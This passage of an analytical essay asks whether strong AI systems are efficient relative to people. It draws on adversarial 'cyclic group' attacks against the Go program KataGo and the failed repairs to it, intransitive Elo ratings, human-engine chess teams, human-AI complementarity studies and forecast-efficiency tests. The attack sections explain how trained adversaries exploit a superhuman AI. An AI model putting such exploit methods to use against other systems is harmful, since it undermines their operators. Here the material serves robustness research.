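More search helps but is not a practical fix, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. In five lost games, the researchers went back to the last position KataGo could still have won and let it search with a billion visits. It still chose a losing move every time.

The attack works by getting KataGo to build a ring of connected stones. The attacker first places a small group of stones that looks dead, and KataGo's stones close around it until they form the ring, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game they analyse, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time up to move 189, with moves that someone who had played for only a few months might have found. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99%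 for most of such a game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it struggle to judge ring-shaped groups because these are very rare in normal play.

The attacker is bad at Go. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server, which ranked it at around 17 kyu, a novice's level. A novice on the research team also beat it. Its search assumed human opponents would play like KataGo, so it predicted their replies badly, but the researchers doubt that a better model of people would have made much difference.

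People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player on the team, learned it by studying the attacker's games, then won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the strongest bot available on the same server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot three, five and nine handicap stones. A professional who received nine stones would almost certainly beat any opponent, human or machine. Taken at face value, these games would mean that Pelrine is more than nine stones stronger than a version of a program that can probably give top professionals two stones.

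### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

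In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training a defender against the latest attacker, then a new attacker against the improved defender. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, in case the type of network caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each of the resulting programs.

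| Repaired network | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All these attackers won by capturing rings. For each of the first three networks, training the attacker took between 9% and 26% of the computation used to train the network it beat. The vision transformer is a less even comparison, because it was trained much less than its attacker and needed around 32,768 visits to play at the level of the best humans. Still, its losses suggest that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program plays only against opponents that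 share its blind spots.

The December 2023 version of KataGo also had an unrelated weakness. At 512 visits, it lost 91% of games to an attacker that exploited it. The attacker induced KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it from recapturing. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

The nine-round defender shows that the repairs failed because they did not carry over to variations of the attack. It lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker could beat it by changing the size or position of the ring, or the stones inside it. To a person, these are all the same trick and equally easy to stop. The training also made the defender worse at ordinary Go, and it lost 66% of its games against the network it had started from when both used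 4,096 visits.

### Winning without efficiency

KataGo is therefore superhuman in normal games but not instrumentally efficient relative to people, because efficiency rules out repeatable mistakes that people can recognise. An amateur who took over before move 189 could have chosen a better move than KataGo did without knowing how the game ended, because she could have seen the ring and the other side closing in on it.

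KataGo was not epistemically efficient either. It estimated its chance of winning at 99% for most of a typical game against an opponent that nearly always beat it. Anyone who knew about the attack could predict that the estimate was too high. Both groups of researchers showed that people can predict one class of KataGo's mistakes, but neither measured how often people can predict its moves in general.

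Tseng and colleagues use a standard they call human robustness, which is close to instrumental efficiency. Suppose an all-knowing observer can pick moments in a game and ask a person of ordinary skill to decide in the program's place. The program is human-robust if there is no moment when the person would consistently and intentionally do much better. This standard is stricter than Arbital's definition in that the person doesn't have to know when to step in, but looser in that small improvements don't count. KataGo fails both tests, because amateurs can stop the ring attacks virtually every time and recognise a ring without an observer's help.

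It is less clear whether KataGo was efficient relative to people before anyone discovered the attack. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness. A player shown the critical position could have saved the ring, but such positions rarely came up and nobody knew to look for them. A program's efficiency relative to people can therefore change when people learn something, even if the program stays the same.

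### Why one rating cannot fit

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats an amateur, and the amateur beats the attacker. These results are intransitive, so no ranking or rating system can fit them.

If each player has a single Elo rating, the rating leads around any loop of players must add up to zero. The three programs in the nine-round repair, which we can call Attacker, Original and Repaired, form such a loop. At 4,096 visits, Attacker beat Original in 97% of games, and Original beat Repaired in 66%. Repaired lost a few percent of games to attackers it had trained against, so suppose it beats Attacker 97% of the time. These win rates correspond to leads of about 604, 115 and 604 points, which add up to 1,323, so single ratings can't fit all three.

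Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, state the general condition. Let $o_{ij}$ be the odds that player $i$ beats player $j$, meaning the chance of a win divided by the chance of a loss. Elo ratings can reproduce all the results exactly when the odds around every loop of three players multiply to one:

$$o_{ij} \times o_{jk} \times o_{ki} = 1$$

For Attacker, Original and Repaired, they multiply to about 2,000.

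Balduzzi and colleagues also examined a loop among three older Go programs that nobody had trained to exploit one another. The programs were Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one using only its value network, which evaluates positions, and the other using only its policy network, which suggests moves. Elo ratings based on eight programs gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

| Pairing | First program's actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
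|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% |

To fix this, Balduzzi and colleagues give each player two extra numbers, $a$ and $b$, as well as a rating $r$. In convenient units, the log of the odds that $i$ beats $j$ becomes

$$r_i - r_j + (a_i b_j - b_i a_j)$$

The term in brackets can represent a cycle of wins. If rock, scissors and paper have equal ratings and $(a, b)$ places them at equal distances around a circle, in that order, each beats the next. With the extra numbers, the method picked the right favourite in all three Go pairings. But it describes each player with three numbers, and it no longer gives a single distance between two players that holds regardless of who else is on the list.

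*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) shows that intransitivity also makes players' final Elo ratings depend on who plays whom. KataGo would have a very high rating on a server full of people and a much lower one on a server full of attackers. This is a problem for Wang and colleagues' estimate that KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 visits, because they reached it by chaining ratings through other programs. ELF OpenGo, one program in the chain, had won all 20 games against four top professionals, so KataGo probably is superhuman, but the 128-visit threshold is less certain.

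*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are transitive but not additive, so Elo can fail even when no players beat each other in a circle. Suppose Anna beats Ben 60% of the time, Ben beats Carl 60% of the time, and Anna beats Carl 60% of the time as well. The order is clear, but the sizes of the gaps are inconsistent, because Elo would predict from the first two results that Anna beats Carl 69% of the time.

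### Where loops occur

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are common among middling players and rare among the strongest and weakest. The height of the spinning top represents skill, and its width represents the amount of cycling at that level. Middling players have many styles that beat some rivals and lose to others. Among the strongest players, skill decides most games. At the weakest level, there is little cycling because few strategies are bad enough to lose to everything.

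Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a loop of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In their construction, each strategy has a number, which the player signals through the order in which they fill their own half of the board. The two players then look up both numbers in a shared table to see who should lose. The table can contain any results, including an enormous loop. The researchers acknowledge that nobody would play like this, so the proof shows that the rules allow such a loop, but not that one occurs between real players.

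Their experiments are more relevant. For most games, they generated around 1,000 players by running standard search programs at different depths, including some that tried to lose. They found the mixture of players that no other player could beat on average, removed its members as the top layer, and repeated this with the rest. A large layer means a lot of cycling. The middle layers were the largest in all the games that people play, but the Go experiment used a 3 by 3 board. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the same pattern in chess when it groups players by rating.

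Wang and colleagues take this theory to imply that results involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive, and they offer their attacker as contrary evidence. I think the two findings can be reconciled. The tip of the spinning top represents nearly unbeatable play, and a program that loses 97% of its games to one opponent isn't nearly unbeatable, even if it easily beats people. Czarnecki and colleagues also sampled general-purpose players and didn't search for a strategy to defeat a particular one, though they mention that training can produce weak strategies that happen to beat their target. The spinning top may therefore describe the players one usually meets but be a poor guide to what a determined opponent could find.

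### Would a better program close the gap?

A defender of KataGo could reply that its weakness was hard to find and is probably temporary. Training the original attacker took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one graphics processor, roughly 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It also required a copy of KataGo to practise on. KataGo also kept playing the same way after a thousand losses, when a person would probably have grown suspicious after a few.

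Wang and colleagues found that their attacker needed more computation to reach a given win rate against repaired networks, and they think much more training against attacks might make exploiting KataGo take too much computation to be practical. Two of the attackers trained against the nine-round defender won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. Defending against a known attack takes little computation, and in the nine-round experiment finding the attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less computation, training against a more varied population of opponents, or letting the program update itself while it is being attacked.

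But a failed attack is weak evidence that a program is safe. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred processor-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The attacker that won 42% of games against the nine-round defender at 65,536 visits had never trained against more than 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues report that another team's network, a hybrid of the convolutional and transformer designs, was more robust but still vulnerable to some ring positions. These results cover networks up to May 2024, so they don't show whether later versions of KataGo still have the weakness.

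The reply is right that the party matters. A machine found the method for the people who first beat KataGo this way, so their victories do not show what unaided players could have discovered. But other players have since used the method without a machine's help against KataGo and four other top programs.

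## Human advice to stronger machines

An amateur who knows the ring attack can save games that KataGo would lose on its own, so KataGo is not instrumentally efficient relative to her. Researchers can test other machines the same way, by giving them a weaker party's advice and checking whether their results improve.

In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Mr Humman loses to the International Master, Mr Assi, and then proposes that they play as a team and cover each other's weaknesses. Assi doubts that Humman could "knowingly" offer him good advice in a serious game. Humman might suggest a good move by accident, but he couldn't tell it apart from his bad ones.

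### What the weaker party adds

Complementarity is the amount by which a team does better than its better member working alone. Let $P(H)$ be the human's performance, $P(A)$ the AI's and $P(H+A)$ the team's. The formula in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, is

$$P(H+A) - \max\{P(H), P(A)\}$$

Many studies report only $P(H+A) - P(H)$, the gain over the human alone, which researchers call augmentation. Someone who copies every answer from a better machine scores high on this measure without contributing anything.

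*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two tasks from one study in which people saw an AI's prediction and then gave their own answer. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Gain over people alone | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
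| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | +17 points | +9 points |

The four points lost on hotel reviews have more than one possible explanation. People may have known nothing that the AI missed, or they may have known something useful but trusted their own judgement in the wrong cases.

We can't tell these apart by calculating the score of a perfect selector, who picks the right answer whenever either party has it, because nearly all of the apparent gain comes from the selector already knowing the answers. If people's mistakes are independent of the AI's, both are wrong in $0.27 \times 0.45$, or about 12%, of cases, so the selector would score 88%, about 15 points more than the AI alone. If we replaced the people with a coin, which is right half the time about whether a review is fake, the selector would still score $1 - 0.27 \times 0.5$, or 86.5%.

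People's answers can also carry information that is too weak to improve on the AI's answers. If people and the AI are each as good at recognising fake reviews as genuine ones, and their mistakes are independent, the AI is right 77% of the time when people agree with it and 69% of the time when they disagree. Disagreement is a reason to be less sure of the AI's answer, but that answer is still more likely to be right than the human one, so no rule that uses only the two answers can beat the AI's own accuracy of 73%.

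People can improve on the AI's accuracy only if they know when to trust themselves. Suppose someone has stayed at the hotels in a tenth of the reviews and is right about 95% of those reviews. If she overrules the AI only on that tenth, the team's accuracy rises by 2.2 percentage points.

A team can also reach an answer that neither member would have given alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes this point about tasks with more than two options, where the human and the AI exchange information before deciding. In such tasks, the team can score higher than the perfect selector.

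### A simulated team

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, used chess programs to separate the knowledge of a team's two players from the way the team combines it. One player was a 1900-rated version of Maia, the network that imitates people, and the other was a version of Leela of about the same strength. The team played any move they agreed on, and a manager chose between their moves when they disagreed. Each team played 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish.

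| Player or manager | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35.2% |
| Maia alone | 40.0% |
| Team managed by Stockfish 14, searching one move deep | 47.8% |
| Team managed by Stockfish 14, best result at any depth | 50.1% |
| Team managed by a network trained on the team's own games | 54.4% |
| Team managed by a program that simulated the rest of the game | 79.9% |

Every manager in the table made the team stronger than Maia, but the manager's own chess skill helped little. Stockfish searching 15 moves deep would have scored 94% playing its own moves, yet as a manager it did barely better than Stockfish searching one move deep. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that a strong manager judges each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. It might choose a sacrifice that wins only if the next six moves are precise, even though Maia and Leela have to find those moves. The trained network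 received only the position, without the two suggested moves, and had learned from results which player to choose in each kind of position.

The researchers then paired the same Maia with increasingly strong versions of Leela, against stronger opponents. At the first step, Stockfish and the trained network still made the team better than Leela alone. With larger gaps, neither did. The simulating program still produced large gains while choosing Maia's move only occasionally. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that the weaker player is right in a few very important decisions, which other managers have difficulty identifying.

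This is the clearest case of useful advice being badly combined, but it probably overstates how useful the advice was, because the simulating program knew how the opponent would reply and could look ahead to the result before choosing. It would have gained something from any second source of moves, just as the perfect selector gained from the coin.

### Centaurs

Kasparov introduced "advanced chess" in 1998. Each player could consult an engine during the game, and such a pair became known as a centaur. The two could plausibly divide the work, since engines were good at tactics and people at long-term plans. Freestyle chess later let teams use any mixture of people and engines. Eight large freestyle tournaments took place between 2005 and 2008, and according to Shoresh and Loewenstein, centaurs consistently finished first, even though engines were superhuman by then.

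Regan, whose model of human errors helps to detect cheating, compared play in these events with play by engines alone. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used Stockfish 4, an engine from 2013, to judge 850 freestyle performances and 849 by unaided engines of the same period. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for agreeing with Stockfish's first choice, but slightly fewer than half of the top places for smallest average error. The comparison of errors was somewhat unfair to the freestyle entrants, because the engines that did best on it came from test matches with more thinking time than the freestyle events allowed.

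People's contribution did not always come from chess skill. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* cites Kasparov's later account, in which skilful handling of several engines could make up for weaker play. It also cites a 2023 study by Krakowski and colleagues, which found that ordinary chess ability predicts results less well once strong engines take part, while skill at choosing and tuning engines matters more. Someone who picks the right engine for a position improves the team without being able to suggest a better move.

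By 2014 the centaurs' lead was small. Nickel's *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports on a tournament of 30 entrants after 18 of its 29 rounds. Against engines playing alone, centaurs had won 24 games, drawn 59 and lost 13. Their score of 55.7% corresponds to a lead of 40 rating points. But they had played White more often, and with equal colours they would have scored about 54%, or 30 points. Over 96 games, this is less than two standard errors from an even score. A centaur still won the tournament. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that Anson Williams of England and his helpers finished a point ahead.

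The comparison didn't fully isolate the effect of human help. Many centaurs used several engines on more than one computer, and some of their lead may have come from the extra engines. The unaided engines also had opening books that people had prepared. Against one private engine running on unusually powerful machines, the centaurs won four games, lost four and drew 22.

Nickel gives an example of how a person's hunch could still help an engine. In one game, Black had a queen check that would have won, but several engines rated the position after it as a draw. The winning line included a rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared only about ten moves later. On an ordinary computer, one leading engine took 80 minutes to first suggest the check, and Black spent three and a half minutes on the move. If someone entered the check and the obvious replies by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about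 half a minute. But Black trusted the engines and traded into a drawn ending. His opponent noticed the check while watching another engine's analysis.

Nickel also lists ways people made the team worse. They entered moves wrongly, misread the analysis and used up time. An engine playing alone could analyse without interruption and sometimes found key moves that centaurs underestimated.

The harm from wrongly overruling an engine matters more as the engine improves. Suppose an engine chooses the wrong move in one position out of 100, and a person overrules it in five. At most one of those changes can correct a mistake, and the rest can only leave the result the same or make it worse. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* calls a person in this position an "asymmetric error channel", though the review adds that people may still be useful for choosing tools or setting goals.

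### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. If human advice still separated good centaurs (human-engine teams) from mediocre ones, the difference should appear in their results. The Correspondence Chess League of America lists the results of every world championship final.

| Final | Years | Games drawn |
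|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43.3% |
| 18th | 2003–2005 | 67.6% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74.3% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 87.5% |

The drop in the last row is misleading because one player lost 13 of his 16 games, and at most four of the other 120 games had a winner. Ten players shared the title in the following final, which ended in 2025.

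Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, has given two rather different accounts of it. In one, *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he denies that the best computers simply won. He calls his new opening moves and long manoeuvres "human inspired and directed", and says engines are weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked.

His article *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* is gloomier. He won only two more games than he lost in the final, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. He goes back to a 2017 game for an example of a human idea that worked. He had prepared a new twelfth move that at first appears to lose a piece. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position a month after the game ended and played a different move.

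In the final, Edwards tried to force an opponent to push a pawn three squares down the board. By his count, the first square took 37 moves. He thought he could force the second, but it would have taken over 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules then allow a draw. He changed plans and drew anyway. He writes that, with the new neural-network engines, long manoeuvres like this may be the main hope people have left.

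Both sides in these games have an engine and a person, so the draws show that one person's contribution rarely exceeds the other's by enough to decide a game, not that people add nothing. If perfect chess is a draw, both sides may also already play too well for further improvement to change the result. A direct test would be to enter an unsupervised engine in a final.

Arbital dates the end of useful human advice to roughly 2016, mainly because a web search turned up no recent news of advanced chess. The 2014 tournament fits that date reasonably well for games lasting a few hours. When people had days for each move and months to prepare, they seem to have kept finding useful moves for at least another year. There is probably no single date, because people give better advice when they have more time.

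### Hand and brain

In hand-and-brain chess, one partner, the brain, names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the other, the hand, decides which move to make with it. Yang's *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess* describes a 2025 study in which eight chess club members, rated from 400 to 2200, each teamed up with a version of Maia rated 1500. Nobody told them how strong it was. On every turn, the player chose which role to take.

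Players switched roles more often in complex positions. They tended to choose the hand role in openings, or when they had many options and no plan, so that Maia would narrow the choice for them. Players had little trust in Maia overall, though those who won trusted it more. They complained that its moves disrupted their plans and that it gave them no feedback. They also found it tiring to choose a role every turn.

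The study measured when people hand over control, not whether doing so helps the team. Yang reports no comparison with Maia alone or the players alone. Each player faced a program rated about the same as they were, so they could have expected to score about half without help, but eight full games are too few to detect anything but a very large change from that.

The format also shows why a strong partner should sometimes avoid naming the piece that has the best move. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) pairs a strong engine as the brain with Maia as the hand, and quotes the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura on avoiding such pieces when his partner is weaker. Suppose the best move is a knight move that wins 95% of the time, but the partner finds it only 60% of the time and otherwise plays a knight move that wins 20% of the time. Naming the knight then gives a 65% chance of winning, so if every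 rook move wins 80% of the time, the brain should name the rook. The stronger player does better by predicting the weaker player's mistakes, as Leela does when it plays without its queen.

### Human and AI teams outside chess

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone conducted a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many tested several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons. The researchers put these on one scale using Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results, with a small correction for sample size.

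| Comparison | Average $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

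On average, then, AI helped people, but the team did worse than its better member alone. The second comparison is slightly biased against teams, because when two partners are equally good, the standard is whichever one happens to score higher in the experiment. But this bias could hardly explain a loss as large as −0.54.

Decision tasks asked people to choose from a fixed set of options, while creation tasks asked for open-ended work such as a text or an image. The gain for creation tasks could be due to chance, because only 34 comparisons involved them, but the difference between the two types of task is less likely to be. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in, which people can leave to the AI while they supply the idea. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

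Whether the human or the AI was better alone mattered even more. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when to ignore the AI, which fits the hotel reviews and the birds. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

These results don't show whether people lacked useful knowledge or combined it badly. In over 95% of cases, the person made the final decision, so they could always override a good suggestion from the AI with a bad judgement of their own. Only three experiments divided the work in advance according to who was better at each part. They averaged +0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show much. The experiments also leave out tasks that one side can't do at all without the other, where the team might gain most. All of them predate the second half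 of 2023, so the AI systems are now old.

### Testing whether experts know something extra

An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still have useful knowledge. Suppose an outcome depends equally on two factors. The algorithm has a precise measurement of the first but no data on the second, while the expert observes both but can judge each only as high or low. The algorithm's forecasts may well be more accurate, but the expert's contain information about the second factor that the algorithm lacks.

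Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for such knowledge. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $\hat{Y}$ the expert's judgement and $X$ the algorithm's inputs. The hypothesis that the expert adds nothing is

$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

which means that, for anyone who already has the inputs, learning the expert's judgement doesn't change the probability of any outcome. The test has four steps:

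1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. In each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two judgements, and leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Count the wrong judgements in the new dataset.
4. Repeat this many times, and see how often the shuffled judgements do as well as the real ones.

If the expert uses only the inputs, swapping the judgements on two cases with identical inputs should make no difference. If the real judgements beat nearly all the shuffled ones, the expert must have used information beyond those inputs.

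Alur and colleagues tried this on 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was sent home but had to come back within 30 days.

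| Rule | Patients admitted | Decisions correct | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The score looks at least as good as the doctors. A cutoff of 1 sends more people home and catches nearly as many of the serious cases. A cutoff of 7 is the most accurate overall, but it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed help, so accuracy alone is a poor guide here.

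The test still found that the doctors knew something beyond the nine facts. Among 1,000 pairs of patients for whom those facts were the same, swapping the doctors' decisions changed the number of mistakes in only 44. In 42 of those, the doctors had admitted the patient who turned out to need it and sent the other home, and in the remaining two they had done the reverse. If the doctors had been guessing within each pair, a split at least this favourable would happen about once in 18 billion attempts.

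The doctors certainly had this knowledge, but its effect was small. They made four mistakes in those pairs, while guessing would have produced about 44. That is about 40 more correct decisions among 2,000 patients, or two percentage points. The effect could hardly have been large, because the doctors admitted nearly everyone and so seldom made different decisions about two similar patients.

A positive result also doesn't show that doctors reason better than an algorithm could. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but they are not among the score's nine inputs. They may not be in the patient's records either, but a doctor can ask the patient about them. If an algorithm had this information too, the doctor might have nothing to add.

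The main weakness of the test is that a decision can affect the outcome it is meant to predict. Patients in hospital may be more likely to receive urgent treatment, which would make the decision to admit them look right. Alur and colleagues point out that a different specialist usually decides on the treatment, and that they counted patients who had to return. Both reduce the problem but don't remove it.

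The same test can come close to checking for epistemic efficiency. If $X$ is the algorithm's prediction instead of its inputs, the test shows whether an expert's judgement adds information to that prediction. If so, someone who knows both can find a pattern in the algorithm's errors. This does not guarantee complementarity, because the extra information may be too weak to change a decision, as with the hotel reviews, or the team may use it badly.

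### Human intervention in AI research

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that over half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks its agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. If those interventions really were necessary, the agents were not yet instrumentally efficient relative to OpenAI's researchers, who could notice problems and fix them.

The figure measures how often people intervened. Showing complementarity would also require the agents' success rate when nobody may step in. Suppose people intervened in 60 out of 100 successful tasks. If all 60 would otherwise have failed, the agents would have had 40 successes alone. If half of those 60 would have succeeded without help, the agents would have had 70. Counting only successes also leaves out any tasks that an intervention spoiled.

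## Forecasting: whether people can correct the machine's estimates

Forecasts are easier to check than research tasks, because a forecast is a number that anyone can later compare with what happened. They are also a natural way to test for epistemic efficiency, which requires that people cannot predict the direction of a machine's errors. Economists were testing forecasts for this property in the 1960s, long before anyone applied it to superintelligence.

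### Errors without a pattern

An efficient forecast $\hat{x}$ of an outcome $x$ has an expected error of zero given everything the other party knows. Errors can average zero overall and still be predictable. If a forecaster is two points too high every Monday and two points too low every Friday, the errors cancel out, but anyone who knows the day of the week can correct them. One can therefore test a forecaster by checking whether something the other party knows predicts the errors.

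Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz picked the forecast itself. In *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (1969), they fitted a straight line to past forecasts and outcomes:

$$x = \alpha + \beta \hat{x} + \varepsilon$$

An efficient forecaster has $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. Suppose someone who forecasts economic growth has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. When she forecasts 4%, growth averages 3%, and when she forecasts 0%, it averages 1%. Her forecasts are too extreme, and a reader who knows no economics can improve them by moving each one halfway towards 2%.

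William Nordhaus's *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987) studied forecasters who revise their forecast of the same event several times. If a forecaster raises the chance of a recession from 20% to 25% and then to 30%, and a reader can tell that 35% is coming next month, the forecaster is reacting to the news too slowly. Nordhaus called forecasters weakly efficient if readers can't predict the direction of their next revision from their earlier ones, and joked that even a random number generator could pass this test. He found that real forecasters often failed it, because their revisions tended to keep going in the same direction.

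The joke works because the test uses only the forecaster's past forecasts. Anyone who knew something about the economy could easily correct the baboon's forecasts.

### A machine that says 70% too often

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for forecasts of whether something will happen. It is the average, over many questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

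Suppose a machine gives 70% to each of a large group of events, and 60% of them happen. Its Brier score is

$$0.6 \times (0.7-1)^2 + 0.4 \times (0.7-0)^2 = 0.25$$

Someone who knows about this bias can replace every 70% with 60%, which lowers the score to 0.24. In general, if events happen with frequency $q$ and the forecaster gives probability $p$, the expected score is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Correcting the bias removes the first term, which here is $0.1^2$, or 0.01. The machine's original score was no better than if it had answered 50% every time, so even an improvement of this size matters.

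The person has to know about the bias beforehand, and that takes data. If 60 out of 100 such events have happened, the bias is fairly clear, because 60 or fewer would happen only about 2% of the time if the machine were unbiased. If 12 out of 20 have happened, the evidence is weak, because 12 or fewer would happen almost a quarter of the time even with an unbiased machine.

Removing the bias doesn't make the machine efficient. Suppose it gives 60% to every event in the group, but a person can sort them into two equal halves, one where 80% of the events happen and one where 40% do. Her score is 0.20, compared with the machine's 0.24. The machine's 60% is right on average, but she knows it is too low for the first half and too high for the second.

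### The comparison with market prices

Arbital's analogy between efficient agents and share prices rests on the limited claim that nobody can reliably predict changes of 10% in the share price of a large American company over a month. A simple method that seems to earn steady profits, such as selling options, probably carries a small risk of losing everything it has made. One commenter on the text describes feeling surrounded by efficient agents while playing a market game. He could see that the prices might be wrong and that he might win a bet, but he was sure he would lose on average if he bet.

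The economist Michael Jensen gave the standard definition of an efficient market in 1978. A market is efficient with respect to a set of information if nobody can make economic profits, meaning profits after costs and an allowance for risk, by trading on that information. Like Arbital's definition, this is relative, so a price can be efficient with respect to the newspapers but not with respect to what the company's finance director knows.

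Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that prices cannot reflect all information if information is costly. Suppose it costs $1,000 to research whether a share is too cheap. If the price already reflected what the research would find, nobody would earn back the $1,000, so nobody would do the research. But then the price would have no research to reflect. The market can settle only if prices stay wrong by enough, on average, to repay the people who investigate them.

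This weakens the analogy between market efficiency and epistemic efficiency. The market still meets Jensen's definition, because the researcher's gains only cover her costs. But epistemic efficiency doesn't take costs into account, and while the researcher is trading, she knows whether the price is too high or too low. The market is therefore epistemically efficient relative to people who have only free information, but not relative to those who have paid for more.

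A machine's forecasts could leave fewer errors for people to correct than a market's prices do. Traders have to recover their research costs by exploiting errors in the price, but a machine's owner can pay for research directly, so funding it doesn't depend on the forecasts staying wrong. A sensible owner will still stop when finding another fact would cost more than it is worth. Someone who already knows that fact can correct the machine without paying to find it.

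### What a worse forecaster can add

Two forecasters estimate the same quantity. Both are unbiased and their errors are independent, but the better one's errors have a variance of 1 and the worse one's a variance of 4. If the better forecaster gets weight $w$ and the worse one the rest, the variance of the combined error is

$$w^2 \times 1 + (1-w)^2 \times 4$$

The variance is smallest, at 0.8, when $w$ is 0.8. If the better forecaster says 10 and the worse one says 15, the best estimate is 11. Anyone who has seen both forecasts can therefore expect the better one to be about 1 too low, so the better forecaster is not efficient relative to the worse one.

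The weights matter because a plain average of the two has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the better forecaster alone. The gain from combining them also shrinks as their errors become more correlated, and with these variances it disappears when the correlation reaches 0.5. At that point, the worse forecaster's estimate is the better one's with unrelated noise added, so a reader should ignore it.

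Most reports on AI forecasting compare accuracy and don't try any combinations. But there is a way to tell from accuracy alone whether a combination would help, provided that both sides answered the same questions. Let $m$ be the machine's forecast and $h$ the human's. Then

$$(h-x)^2 = (m-x)^2 + (h-m)^2 + 2(m-x)(h-m)$$

If the machine is efficient relative to someone who knows $h$, the disagreement $h-m$ cannot predict the machine's error $m-x$, so the last term averages zero. What is left is

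$$\text{human Brier score} - \text{machine Brier score} = \text{average of } (h-m)^2$$

An efficient machine must be more accurate than the human by exactly the average squared disagreement between them. If its lead is smaller, moving its forecasts partway towards the human's would improve them.

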